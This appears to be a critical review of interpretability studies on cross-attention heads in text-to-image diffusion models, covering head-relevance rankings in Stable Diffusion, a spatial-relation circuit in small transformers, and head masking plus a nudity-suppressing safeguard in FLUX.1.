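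For nine concepts, Park and colleagues plotted the CLIP similarity between the images and the concept's word against the number of heads weakened. Each point averages 30 to 150 images. Material had 150, from ten materials, five objects and three seeds. The similarity fell faster when the most relevant heads were weakened first.

### Comparison with random orders

The two curves for a concept meet at both ends, where either no heads or all 128 are weakened. The area between them measures how much the order matters. Park and colleagues computed it for six concepts, using the HRV ranking and three random orders of the heads. The second column of the table gives the number of test words that were also used to build the ranking.

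| Concept | Test words also used in the ranking | HRV | Random order 1 | Random order 2 | Random order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0 of 10 | 6.63 | −1.94 | 5.85 | 1.68 |
| Color | 0 of 10 | 7.33 | −1.83 | −3.39 | 5.33 |
| Animals | 0 of 10 | 8.13 | 3.02 | 0.19 | −2.91 |
| Image Style | 5 of 10 | 9.46 | −1.81 | −1.89 | 2.20 |
| Furniture | 8 of 10 | 14.42 | −5.48 | 8.38 | 2.99 |
| Geometric Patterns | 3 of 5 | 14.75 | 4.29 | 0.14 | −3.61 |
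| Average | | 10.12 | −0.63 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

The average area is 10.12 for the HRV and 0.62 for the random orders. The true average for random orders is zero, because reversing an order swaps its two curves and flips the sign of the area. The HRV's areas therefore need to be compared with the spread of the random areas around zero, but three random orders per concept are too few to estimate that spread reliably. On Material, one random order reached 5.85, not far below the HRV's 6.63.

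The HRV ranking beat all three random orders for each of the six concepts. A worthless ranking would do this for any one concept a quarter of the time, so a single concept is weak evidence. It would do this for all six only about once in 4,000 tries, if the comparisons were independent. Across the 18 random areas, the typical distance from zero is about 3.8. By comparison, the HRV's result for Geometric Patterns is very unlikely to be luck, but its result for Material is less than twice the typical distance and could be. The evidence that HRVs rank heads better than chance is therefore good overall but weakest for Material, the concept used in the copper example.

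The three concepts tested only on new words have the three smallest areas. This could be because the ranking works best on the words used to create it. It could also be that CLIP similarity can fall further when a sofa is missing than when a colour is, which would enlarge the area for Furniture under any good ranking. Testing Furniture with ten new words would help distinguish between these explanations. Park and colleagues gave no areas for Nature Scenes or Fruits and Vegetables, the other two concepts tested only on new words.

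The random orders also aren't matched by layer, so the top heads for Furniture may just be concentrated in layers where any disturbance does a lot of damage.

### How much of the copper do eleven heads supply?

A factor of −2 reverses what a head adds instead of removing it, so the count of 11 heads out of 128 understates how many produce the copper.

Suppose that each head $i$ adds an amount $a_i$ of copper to the bowl, and that these amounts simply add up to a total $A$. Weakening a head turns $a_i$ into $-2a_i$, so the total drops by $3a_i$. After weakening a set of heads $H$, the bowl has

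$$A-3\sum_{i\in H}a_i$$

left. This reaches zero as soon as the heads in $H$ supply a third of the copper between them. If all 128 heads supplied equal amounts, any 43 would be enough. The ranking clearly beats that, with 11 from the top against 71 from the bottom. For the sofa in Stable Diffusion XL, the equal-share figure is about 433 heads, which also lies between the observed 211 and 711.

By the same arithmetic, the top 11 heads supply about a third of the copper, the bottom 71 another third, and the 46 in between the rest. A typical top-ranked head would then contribute six or seven times as much as a typical bottom-ranked one, but copper would still be spread over most of the network.

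These shares are very rough, since the heads' effects don't simply add up and a bowl may stop looking like copper well before the total reaches zero. Weakening the bottom 71 heads may also remove the copper by ruining the picture. Repeating the experiment with a factor of 0 would show how many heads must be switched off to remove the copper when no head's output is reversed.

The cumulative design also can't show what any one head does. Weakening one of the 11 may have caused nearly all of the effect, or the effect may have required weakening all of them. To find out, researchers have to ablate single heads, as some have done in Stable Diffusion.

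### Does weakening remove only the intended concept?

The CLIP curves measure the drop in the target concept, but Park and colleagues don't subtract the drop in other concepts, so the curves don't show how specific the effect is to the target. In the images, they report that weakening heads from the bottom of the ranking tends either to preserve the image for longer or to remove unrelated content first.

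Their best evidence for specificity comes from a pair of more complicated images in Stable Diffusion XL. They added a concept called Physical and Chemical Processes, with the words melting, rusting, boiling, freezing and burning, and recomputed all the rankings. They then used the prompt "a plastic car melting" and weakened the heads in two orders. The car outlasted the melting when they weakened the top heads for Physical and Chemical Processes first, and the melting outlasted the car when they weakened the top heads for Vehicles first.

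This double dissociation is hard to explain by generic damage or a fragile concept. The separation wasn't perfect, since weakening the heads for melting also affected the plastic early on, though the plastic took longer to vanish. In the second image, "a metal chair rusting", the rust disappeared before the metal. Two pictures are a small sample, and "melting" and "rusting" were both among the words used for the ranking. Still, the design is better than the random-order comparison, and scoring the results on many prompts would make it a much stronger test.

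### The choice of concepts

Each point goes to only one concept, so a head's score for Material depends on the other 33 concepts in the list. Some of these concepts overlap. Texture includes "smooth", "rough" and "glossy", all of which could describe a metal bowl. Shape includes "hexagon", and Geometric Patterns includes "hexagons". Adding a concept called Metals would probably take many points from Material, even though the model would be unchanged.

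Park and colleagues tested this by adding a 35th concept, Tableware, and rebuilding all the lists. The lists for the original 34 concepts looked very similar, and the new list worked in two weakening examples. This suggests that small additions cause little disruption. But Tableware names a kind of object, and a new concept that means nearly the same as an old one would be a harder test.

Competition between similar concepts may also explain one of the method's failures. For Facial Expressions, Stable Diffusion XL drew the faces that the prompts asked for, yet there was no meaningful difference between weakening heads from the top of the ranking and from the bottom. Park and colleagues suspect that words such as "happy", "confused" and "disgusted" are too broad to represent the concept. Another possibility is that the patches of a smiling face match "mouth" or "woman" better than "smiling",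 so the points go to Facial Features and People instead. The result could also reflect how the model works, if heads throughout the network contribute about equally to expressions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so a failed ranking isn't evidence that a concept has no particular location.

Counting and Lighting Conditions failed because Stable Diffusion XL often didn't distinguish "three" from "four", or "natural light" from "spotlight", even with all its heads intact.

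### Strengthening heads

If the top heads for a concept really help to produce it, turning them up should bring out the concept where the model neglects it. Park and colleagues tried this on ambiguous words. Given "A vase in lavender color", Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to add lavender flowers. Their remedy multiplies each head's attention to the word "lavender" by

$$r_h=2\,v_h^{\text{wanted}}-v_h^{\text{unwanted}},$$

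where $v_h$ is head $h$'s entry in the HRV, the wanted concept is Color and the unwanted one is Plants. A head with entries of 3 for Color and 0.5 for Plants gets a factor of 5.5. A head with the two entries swapped gets −2, the same reversal as in the weakening experiment.

They chose ten prompts that the model often misreads, including "An Apple device on a table" and "A crane flying over a grass field", and generated ten images for each, with and without the correction. Raters looked at five images at a time and counted those that showed only the intended meaning. The correction reduced the share of misread images from 63.0% to 15.9%.

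This is a large improvement, and it complements the weakening result because here changing the heads adds something that was missing. But the correction mixes two operations, strengthening some heads and reversing others. Park and colleagues also tried the Color list alone, which has only positive factors. This fixed some prompts but failed on others, probably because the unwanted meaning was too strong. For "A single rusted nut", even the full correction removed the food without producing the hardware, which suggests that removing a meaning was easier than supplying one.

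The raters compared the method with the unmodified model. Shuffling the same factors among the heads would be a useful extra control, because it would show how much of the improvement depends on which heads get which factor. In Stable Diffusion XL, the correction removed the flowers for "A rose-colored vase", but the rose colour tended to spread over most of the picture. Park and colleagues suspect that with 1,300 heads some entries become too large, and suggest capping them.

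They also added the HRV to Hertz and colleagues' editing method, for instance to turn a rainy scene into a foggy one. Raters preferred the results to those of the next-best method by 2.39 to 1 for image styles and 2.53 to 1 for weather. Besides rescaling the heads, however, the new version stops copying the old word's attention map onto the new word, and this change could improve the edits without any ranking of heads.

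### Matching a word and supplying its content

*Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) criticises HRVs and related work for analysing attention maps instead of how a head turns text into visual features. This criticism is correct for the ranking, because an HRV uses only a head's queries and keys. A head could match "metal" better than it matches any other word and still add nothing metallic to the image.

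The criticism applies less to the weakening experiment, which changes what the heads add. If many heads at the top of the Material ranking matched the word but contributed nothing, weakening them would have little effect and the copper would take longer to disappear, which would make the HRV's results look worse.

Bae and colleagues also question whether a head is the right unit. They apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts, to the matrix that turns a head's text input into its output. Each part responds to one direction in the text vectors and writes one direction into the image. To find the parts that matter for Van Gogh's style, they look for those whose response changes most between prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style".

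Some heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1 responded strongly to Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso alike, but the pattern of parts involved within each head differed by painter. Reversing such a head would disturb all three styles. Bae and colleagues compared scaling the top 10% of parts, wherever they lay in the network, with scaling the top 10% of whole heads, and argue that scaling parts allows more precise control. They show only sample images, without scores, so it's hard to say how much more precise it is. Their ranking also leaves out the attention weights, so a head can rank high for a style even if the image patches rarely attend to the words that describe it.

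### Using the ranking to find objects in the picture

Researchers also use attention maps to find which part of an image a word refers to. This is localisation in the picture, not in the model, but it gives an independent check on the ranking. The standard method is DAAM, from Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*. It takes a word's cross-attention maps from every head, layer and denoising step, enlarges them to the same size, and adds them up:

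$$D(x,y)=\sum_{\text{steps, layers, heads}}\tilde A(x,y).$$

A pixel counts as part of the object if its total is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the highest total. Tang and colleagues compared the resulting outlines with hand-drawn ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the area that they cover together. With $\tau=0.4$, DAAM reached a mean IoU of 64.8% for common object types in Stable Diffusion 2.0. The best other method not trained on labelled outlines reached 35.8%, and the best method trained on them reached 84.0%.

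DAAM weights every head equally. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, use only the heads ranked highest by an HRV, roughly the top 20–25%. They generated 100 pictures of ten animals with Stable Diffusion 1.4, took reference outlines from a separate segmentation model, and averaged the maps of the 30 top-ranked heads for Animals.

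| Heads used | Mean IoU, τ = 0.3 | Mean IoU, τ = 0.4 | Mean IoU, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| Top 20 | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| Top 30 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| Top 40 | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| Bottom 30 | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The top 30 heads beat DAAM at all three thresholds, but the top 20 do worse than DAAM at all three, and the top 40 do worse at 0.4. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it did best on these same 100 images, so the margin of about two points at the best threshold may shrink on new ones. Seven of the ten animals were also among the words used to build the ranking.

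The gap between the top 30 and the bottom 30 heads is much larger, at 16 points for $\tau=0.4$, and is unlikely to come from tuning. Heads that rank high for Animals attend more accurately to the animal in the picture, but the bottom 30 still reach 0.617, so they also attend to it to some extent. This agrees with the weakening results, in which the ranking separates stronger from weaker contributors but doesn't divide the heads into those that handle a concept and those that don't.

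In another example, the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the attention maps of the 30 top heads for Animals covered the rodent, and those of the 30 top heads for Electronics covered the computer mouse. The maps from all heads together covered both. This suggests that different heads can link the same word to different objects in one picture, but showing that the first group produces the rodent and the second the device would require weakening each group in turn.

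## A small transformer trained from scratch: one head for position, one for shape

Stable Diffusion learned from pictures of almost everything, so it is hard to trace one concept from the prompt to the image. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, made this easier by training small image generators from scratch on the simple task of drawing two coloured shapes in the arrangement a prompt describes. In one model, a single head was crucial for putting the shapes in the right places. When Wang and colleagues changed only the text encoder, the information about position moved to a different word of the prompt.

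### Two shapes and eight relations

A program drew 10,000 training images of 128 × 128 pixels. Each shows two different shapes, chosen from a circle, a square and a triangle, with one red and one blue, placed at random on a grey background. The caption gives the position of one shape relative to the other, as in "red square is above blue circle". The tests use eight relations: above, below, left, right and the four diagonals. The captions vary the wording ("higher than" for "above") and leave out each colour word half the time.

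The networks follow the PixArt design, so the prompt reaches the image only through cross-attention. The largest has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each, 144 in all, and divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. The main comparison is between two text encoders:

- T5-XXL is a large pretrained language model. Its vector for each word depends on the whole sentence.
- Random embeddings give each token a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the sentence. The vector for "circle" contains nothing about the words around it.

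An image-analysis program scored the results by finding the outlines of the shapes, checking their colours and comparing their centres. An image counts as correct on the relation only if it contains exactly one object matching each description. With random embeddings, the largest model drew both objects correctly in 85.5% of images and also got the relation right in 84.3%, so when it drew the right objects, it nearly always put them in the right places. The T5 model did about as well, getting the relation right in 80.8% of images.

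Wang and colleagues also tried random embeddings without the code for word order, so "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" gave the network the same input. This model drew the right shapes in 85.9% of images, the right colours on those shapes in 41.5%, and the right relation in 20.7%. Each score is about half the previous one, as expected if the model assigned the colours and the order of the shapes at random.

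### Finding two heads among 144

Each head produces a new attention map at each of the 14 denoising steps, for every image. Wang and colleagues had more than ten million maps to search. The shapes also appear in different places in different images, so averaging the raw maps would blur any pattern. Their method, attention synopsis, averages by category of token instead:

1. Generate 49 images for a prompt and outline the shapes in each finished image.
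2. Go back to the attention maps recorded along the way and select the patches where, say, the square ended up.
3. Average the attention from those patches to one category of word, such as the relation words.
4. Average over the denoising steps, which leaves one number per head.

They repeated this for 96 prompts. In the model with random embeddings, one head, L2H8 (layer 2, head 8, counting from zero), dominated the attention from the first-named object to the relation words. For the second-named object, a small number of heads did this. Another head, L4H3, consistently linked each object to its own shape word, whatever the relation and whichever shape came first in the prompt.

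L2H8 attends to the relation word from the first denoising step, when the image is pure noise and contains no shapes yet. Its attention pattern therefore can't depend on where the shapes are. It probably depends on the positional embedding, a fixed vector that marks each patch's place in the grid.

Wang and colleagues checked this with the head's learned matrices alone. Let $p_s$ be the positional embedding of patch $s$ and $v$ the vector for a relation word after the network's text-input layer. The head's matching score for that patch and word is, up to a constant,

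$$\Phi(s)=(p_sW_Q)\cdot(vW_K),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce its queries and keys. The 64 scores form a small map of the picture. For "above", L2H8's map rises smoothly from the bottom of the grid to the top.

The same calculation can also be used to search for heads without generating any images, a method Wang and colleagues call weight-space screening. It compares each head's map with an ideal ramp that rises steadily in the direction of the relation. The method subtracts the mean from both, computes their cosine similarity, and averages it over the relations. A score near 1 means the head has the right gradient for all the relations, and a score near −1 means it has the reverse gradient.

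Screening treats the positional embedding as the entire query, although real queries also contain what earlier layers added. It produces only a shortlist of heads, so Wang and colleagues recommend ablating any head it finds.

### How the circuit places a square

For the prompt "red square is above blue circle", the proposed circuit has two stages:

1. L2H8 compares each patch's position with the word "above". Patches near the top match it better, attend to it more and receive more of its value vector. This addition acts as a tag, marking where the first-named object belongs.
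2. L4H3 compares the tagged patches with the shape words. Patches with the tag for the first object match "square", so the head adds information about a square there.

L2H8's map for "below and right" is the sum of its maps for "below" and "right", so diagonal relations need no separate mechanism. The tag means the same thing for every relation, which lets L4H3 place a square without information about "above". Presumably the code for word order matches the first object's tag to the first shape word.

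The timing fits this account. L2H8 is active from the start, and L4H3 is most active at steps 4 to 8. In one example from Wang and colleagues, both objects become clearly visible at their final positions in the model's running estimate of the finished image at steps 4 to 6.

They also tested the link between the two heads by adding L2H8's output to the positional embeddings and feeding the result to L4H3. L4H3 then attended from the tagged places to the word "square". Without L2H8's output, its attention showed no obvious pattern. The tag is therefore sufficient to direct L4H3's attention. But the test measured only attention, so it doesn't show that a square would appear in the tagged place.

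### What masking the two heads removes

For the ablations, Wang and colleagues masked one category of word in one head at a time. Masking the relation words in L2H8 lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and masking the shape words in L4H3 lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Masking the same words in other heads had little effect. These results are close to a double dissociation, except that the two tests masked different words as well as different heads.

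The 67% baseline is odd, because the intact model scored 84.3% in the general evaluation (264 prompts, 50 images each). Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their stricter score, which doesn't accept a diagonal placement as "above", is still 75.8% in the general evaluation, so the scoring rule can't account for the whole gap. Poorly drawn shapes are also an unlikely cause, since the baseline for shapes (90%) is slightly higher than in the general evaluation (87.7%).

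The ablation may have used harder prompts, fewer images or a different copy of the weights, since Wang and colleagues evaluated both the final weights and a running average of them. The paper doesn't specify the prompts, number of images or weights used for the ablation. The 34-point drop is large enough that L2H8 clearly matters, but the size of the drop could change with another set of prompts.

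How bad is 33%? Wang and colleagues say that their main results use the looser score, under which "above" requires only that the first object's centre be more than 8 pixels higher. Suppose the model drew both objects correctly but placed them at random, as in the training images, where each centre falls within a range of 94 pixels. The chance of satisfying "above" would be

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{8}{94}\right)^2\approx 0.42 .$$

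A diagonal relation must satisfy two such conditions, so random placement gets it right with a probability of about 0.42², or 0.18. The average over four straight and four diagonal relations is about 30%, so an accuracy of 33% is close to random placement. If the model often failed to draw the right objects in this test, random placement would score below 30%, and some information about position must have survived the ablation. In either case, L2H8 is nearly necessary for the relation in this model.

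With the shape words masked in L4H3, the model still drew the right pair of shapes 76% of the time, far above the one-third expected if it drew two different shapes at random. Most of the information about shape must therefore reach the image by other routes, even though masking the shape words in any other single head had minimal effect. Several heads may carry this information. Masking the shape words in L4H3 and a second head together would test this.

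The shape score may also miss part of what L4H3 does. It counts an image as correct if a square and a circle appear anywhere, even in each other's places. If L4H3's main contribution is to put each shape at its own tag, masking it could cause many swaps, which would lower the relation score but not the shape score.

The relation heads also appear in two smaller models with random embeddings. The smallest model, with nine cross-attention heads, has no relation head and gets the relation right about 5% of the time. This agrees with the circuit account, but a model this small also often fails to draw the objects.

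### With T5, the relation moves to another word

The same search found no head in the T5 model that clearly stood out for its attention to relation words. Wang and colleagues then masked one word of the prompt at a time instead of one head. Masking the relation word, the colour words or filler words had little effect. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and masking the second lowered shape, binding (putting the right colour on the right shape) and relation accuracy by 50%. Masking the end-of-sentence marker ruined the images altogether. This was an early sign that tokens with no content of their own can matter, as they also do in the much larger FLUX.2 and Krea 2.

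Wang and colleagues conclude that T5 mixes the relation into its vectors for the shape words. In "red square is above blue circle", T5's vector for "circle" contains information about "above", so the generator doesn't need to attend to the word "above".

Masking "circle" is only partial evidence for this. An image with no circle automatically fails the relation test, so masking the word would lower relation accuracy even if T5's vector for it contained nothing about position. A better clue is that masking "above" has so little effect, which means the relation must reach the image through some other word.

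Wang and colleagues modelled the second shape word's vector as a sum of four parts: the word's own shape, its colour, the other shape and the relation. The relation uniquely explained 12.1% of the variation in T5's output. After the generator's own text-input layer, its share rose to 21.3%, the largest of the four, while the share for the word's own shape fell from 37.5% to 14.9%. Training had apparently made that layer emphasise the relation.

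They then changed the relation by arithmetic. In the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they replaced the vector for "square" with

$$V'_{\text{square}}=V_{\text{square}}-V_{\text{lower left}}+2\,V_{\text{lower right}} .$$

The prompt still contained "lower left", but the shapes moved to match "lower right", and their colours and outlines stayed largely the same. This is much stronger evidence than the masking, because it shows that changing one shape word is sufficient to change the layout without destroying either object. However, doubling the vector made the change stronger than a simple swap. Wang and colleagues also describe a systematic shift without giving a success rate.

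The relation vectors also made weight-space screening possible for T5. The program uses the part of the second shape word's vector that stands for "above", instead of the vector for "above" itself. In the largest T5 model, this screening identified head 7 of layer 3, which converts the relation into a gradient over the picture much as L2H8 does. So the T5 model has a relation head too, but the head gets the relation from a shape word. A researcher who masked only "above" in each head would probably conclude, wrongly, that no head handles position.

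### Adding "the" to the prompt

The training captions never put "the" before a shape. Wang and colleagues added it before the second shape, so the prompt became "red square is above the blue circle". The table gives results for the largest model with each text encoder, including one they trained with a CLIP text encoder.

| Text encoder | Both objects correct | With "the" | Relation correct | With "the" |
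|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 85.5% | 87.7% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 82.0% | 89.4% | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 77.2% | 80.5% | 75.9% | 78.2% |

With T5, the objects improved slightly, but relation accuracy fell by 31 points, nearly 40% of its original value. Removing "is" instead lowered relation accuracy to 60.8%. The errors were systematic. With "the" added, the first shape was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, compared with close to zero for the original wording.

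Wang and colleagues traced this to the vector for the second shape word. Adding "the" moves that vector partly along the directions that represent spatial relations, so the relation head responds as if the prompt had specified a different layout. The average cosine similarity between the head's gradient and the ideal one went from −0.98, a nearly perfect reverse gradient, to 0.45.

Wang and colleagues contrast this fragile T5 circuit with the robust one that random embeddings produce. But the CLIP results show that mixing the relation into another word needn't make a model fragile. In masking tests, a smaller CLIP model behaved nearly the same way as T5. Masking the relation word had little effect, and masking the second shape word had the largest. Yet "the" did no harm to either CLIP model, perhaps because it moves CLIP's vectors in directions unrelated to position. Measuring that movement,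 as Wang and colleagues did for T5, would show whether this is the reason.

The CLIP model also shows that positioning need not depend on one head. Screening the smaller model's 36 cross-attention heads identified two in the first layer whose gradients run in opposite directions. Ablating either one disturbed the layout, and ablating both lowered relation accuracy towards one in eight, the chance level under the strict score. Shape, colour and binding also worsened somewhat, so the effect was less specific than in the model with random embeddings.

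Li and Wang ran a more detailed ablation on a T5 model of the same size in *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*. Zeroing head 0 of layer 0 lowered relation accuracy from 84% to 35%. Zeroing it together with head 2 of layer 1 lowered accuracy by 64 points, about 9 more than the sum of their separate effects. No other head they tested added noticeably to the drop in this way.

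The second stage, which attaches colours and shapes to the right places, was harder to find. Li and Wang located it across layer 2, but ablating that layer alone had almost no effect. When they ablated layer 0 as well, colour and shape accuracy fell by much more than the separate effects would predict. This resembles the modest effect of L4H3 with random embeddings. Only one of the circuit's two stages was concentrated in a few heads, even in a model with 36 cross-attention heads and a task with two shapes.

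Li and Wang say the two positioning heads respond to the relation word itself. This is difficult to reconcile with the earlier finding that masking this word has little effect with T5. The two models may have learned different solutions. If so, the location of a concept can vary between training runs as well as between text encoders.

### From two shapes to full-size generators

Wang and colleagues also tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained text-to image generator. The first obstacle was the model's poor accuracy on relations between objects. Some objects tend to appear on the left whatever the prompt specifies, and once they accounted for such biases and for different seeds, only 8 of 30 object pairs gave results clearly better than chance. On the other 22, there was little accuracy for an ablation to remove.

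Wang and colleagues ran the masking test on PixArt-Sigma with their best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some spread over the nouns. The small T5 model showed nearly the opposite pattern, even though PixArt-Sigma also uses a T5 encoder. This is only one prompt, but it means the choice of encoder alone doesn't determine which word the generator relies on. The rest of the training, or the wording of the captions, must also matter. Screening picked out three likely relation heads in PixArt-Sigma, but Wang and colleagues report no ablation of them, so their role in generating the image remains unproven.

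In larger models, relations do seem to spread to other words. Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, used versions of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion and trained a classifier to identify the relation between two objects from the attention maps for the objects' words. They obtained the maps by running existing images backwards through the generator with a caption. When the image showed a dog to the left of a cat but the caption placed the dog above the cat, the classifier predicted "above".

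The maps for "dog" and "cat" therefore contained traces of the relation word that were strong enough to override the visible layout. This resembles the mixing in the small T5 and CLIP models. However, a classifier can find such traces even if the generator doesn't use them. *Follow the Flow* (2025) reports that, after text encoding, the meaning of an item in the prompt is typically held in just one or two of its tokens. Heads that depend heavily on a single shape word may therefore not be limited to a toy task.

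The best causal evidence from a large model comes from *DifFRACT* (2026), which altered features, learned patterns of activity within a layer, instead of heads. In FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, it found features for "left" and "right" in the part of the network that processes the prompt. For prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", strengthening the "right" feature and weakening the "left" one put the red object in the right half of 85% of images. Weakening "left" alone by the same amount did so in only 39%. The opposite change preserved the layout in 97.5%, as expected, because the red object was already on the left. The test covered 16 prompts with five seeds each, and the labellers didn't know which change had produced each image.

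The *DifFRACT* result makes it plausible that large generators also have identifiable parts that control position, but it doesn't show that these parts are single heads or that they work by tagging patches. The gradient over positions is the part of the toy circuit most likely to carry over, since it appeared with all three kinds of text encoder. The division into one head for position and one for shape is much less likely to carry over, because it breaks down even in small models when the encoder changes. An experimenter looking for the heads that handle "above" in a full-size generator should therefore mask the object words as well as the relation word, and ablate promising heads together before ruling any of them out.

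## FLUX.1: masking a concept's word in its most sensitive heads

FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 heads and is far larger than the models Wang and colleagues trained. Zhang and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly image patches attend to a concept's word, then masked the word in heads from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Their main example is "nude", because they wanted to stop the model from producing sexual images. Masking the word in the top 5% of heads, about 68, removed the nudity.

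### Measuring a head's sensitivity

A head's sensitivity to a word is the average attention that image patches give to it, counting only the patches that attend to it most. For head $k$ and the word at position $t$,

$$S_k(t)=\frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{i\in\Omega_k}A_k[i,t],$$

where $A_k[i,t]$ is the weight that patch $i$ puts on the word, and $\Omega_k$ contains the 5% of patches with the highest weights. In a 512 × 512 picture, that is about 51 patches. Most objects fill only part of a picture, so an average over all patches would understate a head that attends to "dog" strongly but only from the dog itself.

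The 1,368 scores for a word make up its attention head vector. For "nude", only a few are high, mainly in blocks 6 to 27. Ordinary objects show a similar concentration. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini, Google's language model, write 15 prompts for each of 100 kinds of object, and measured every head's sensitivity to the object's word. The top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. The average head in this group is therefore nearly 70 times as sensitive as the average head outside it.

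The vectors also differ reliably between words. A simple classifier that guesses the object by finding the most similar vector among known examples was right 98.7% of the time. This may show only that the vector identifies the word, not anything about the picture. Accuracy was highest, at nearly 100%, in the first denoising step, when the image is still noise, and fell to about 94% by the last.

Vectors from a single block reached at most 90.2%, compared with 99.6% for the full vector in the same test, and several blocks stayed below 60%. So although a few heads account for most of the attention to a word, the pattern that distinguishes one word from another is spread across many blocks.

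### Masking from the top and from the bottom

Zhang and colleagues zeroed the attention from image patches to the word "nude" in selected heads. Masking the word in the most sensitive 5% of heads was enough to remove the nudity. When they started with the least sensitive heads instead, the picture still showed nudity after they had masked the word in 99% of all heads, leaving only about 14 unmasked.

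The contrast is striking, but the evidence is a set of sample pictures for one concept. Zhang and colleagues don't report a scorer or the number of prompts for this test, and they don't compare the top heads with random ones or measure what else changed in the pictures.

The prompt used to map the sensitivity to "nude" also describes a bare breast in other words. If the sample pictures came from that prompt, the nudity could have survived the masking from the bottom partly because of those words. But then it would be harder to explain why masking "nude" in 68 heads removed it.

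### Particular heads or total attention?

A simpler explanation is that the concept disappears once the image patches lose enough attention to the word, whichever heads that attention came from. The published numbers can't rule this out.

Going by the figures for ordinary objects, masking the top 5% of heads removes 78.2% of the total sensitivity. Masking the bottom 99% removes everything except the top 1%'s share, which Zhang and colleagues don't state. If that share is above 21.8%, masking from the bottom removed less attention than masking from the top, and the simpler explanation predicts both results. This only requires the top 14 heads to be about 1.4 times as sensitive as the average head in the top 5%, which is very likely in such a steep ranking.

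A random control wouldn't settle the matter, because 68 random heads would have only about 5% of the total sensitivity on average. A better test would compare groups with equal totals. The 1,300 heads outside the top 5% have 21.8% between them, and the top 20 heads have at least as much. An experimenter could mask the word in each group on many prompts. If nudity fell equally in both cases, the effect would depend on the total. If masking the word in the top heads had a much larger effect, the choice of heads would matter.

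### Reading a word and depicting it

Even a clear result for the top heads would show where image patches attend to the word "nude", not where the model represents nudity. Zhang and colleagues rank the heads by their attention to the word and then mask that attention. Masking therefore barely changes a head that pays little attention to the word, even if that head affects the image in other ways.

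Suppose a head in block 15 copies information from "nude" into the image patches, and a head in block 40 uses it to draw skin. The second head attends to other image patches and may give the word no attention. Its sensitivity would then be near zero, and masking the word there would have no effect, even if the picture depended on that head. The feed-forward layers, which have no attention weights, could also help draw the skin.

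Finding out would require zeroing whole heads. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, suggest how much the two operations can differ. They studied attention sinks, tokens that attract far more attention than their content would suggest. In FLUX.1-dev, they chose the 50 heads that concentrate most on a single token. Lowering the logits of the most-attended tokens by 10 in those heads, which nearly masks them, reduced four measures of image quality and fit to the prompt by 0.19% on average. Removing the heads' entire output reduced them by 4.19%.

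Those 50 heads contribute something beyond what they take from the tokens they attend to most. The modest damage also suggests that zeroing the 68 heads most sensitive to "nude" might leave a usable picture, although the two sets of heads probably differ.

### From one demonstration to 100 prompts

Zhang and colleagues also built a safeguard that finds and suppresses risky words while FLUX is drawing:

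1. It computes an attention head vector for every token in the prompt, and updates the vectors during denoising.
2. It compares each vector with a reference vector for sexual words, averaged over ten prompts, and with reference vectors for 100 ordinary objects.
3. It gives the token a risk score in each head, which is the similarity to the sexual reference minus the similarity to the closest object. In heads that are more sensitive to sexual words than to objects, the subtracted part counts for less.
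4. Where the score is positive, it subtracts 50 times the score from the token's logits. A score of 0.1 lowers them by 5, which cuts the token's weight to under 1% of its former value before softmax rescales the row.

They tested this on 100 explicitly sexual prompts and counted detections by NudeNet, a program that finds body parts in images. On FLUX, the count fell to 45.9% of the unprotected model's, while the best of six other methods left 61.3%. On Qwen-Image, another diffusion transformer, it fell to 38.0%. These percentages compare detection counts, not the share of images that show nudity.

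NudeNet also counts bellies, armpits and feet. Bellies and armpits make up just over half of the remaining detections on FLUX. Detections of female breasts fell by 56% on FLUX and by 74% on Qwen-Image. Three human raters also saw a partial improvement, from 3.70 to 2.39 on a five-point scale of explicitness, where 2 means mildly suggestive and 3 means partial nudity.

Masking removed the nudity completely in the demonstration, while the safeguard only roughly halved the detections. In the demonstration, the experimenters knew which word to mask and set its weight to zero. The safeguard has to find the words itself, in prompts that may express the same content in several ways. It also lowers their weights by varying amounts and stops acting in the last part of denoising. Weak suppression explains part of the gap, since raising the factor from 50 to 300 brought the figure on FLUX down to 29.7%.

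The demonstration may also have used an easy prompt. One could test how often the original result holds by masking the known sexual words in the top 5% of heads for all 100 prompts and scoring the pictures with NudeNet.

The safeguard's success is also weak evidence that a small group of "nude" heads exists, because the safeguard can lower attention in any of the 1,368 heads. The special treatment of sensitive heads in step 3 did help, since even a factor of 300 left 56.8% of detections without it, compared with 29.7% with it. But it can only raise a risk score, so it increases the total suppression as well as directing it at particular heads. Giving the same adjustments to randomly chosen heads would separate the two effects.

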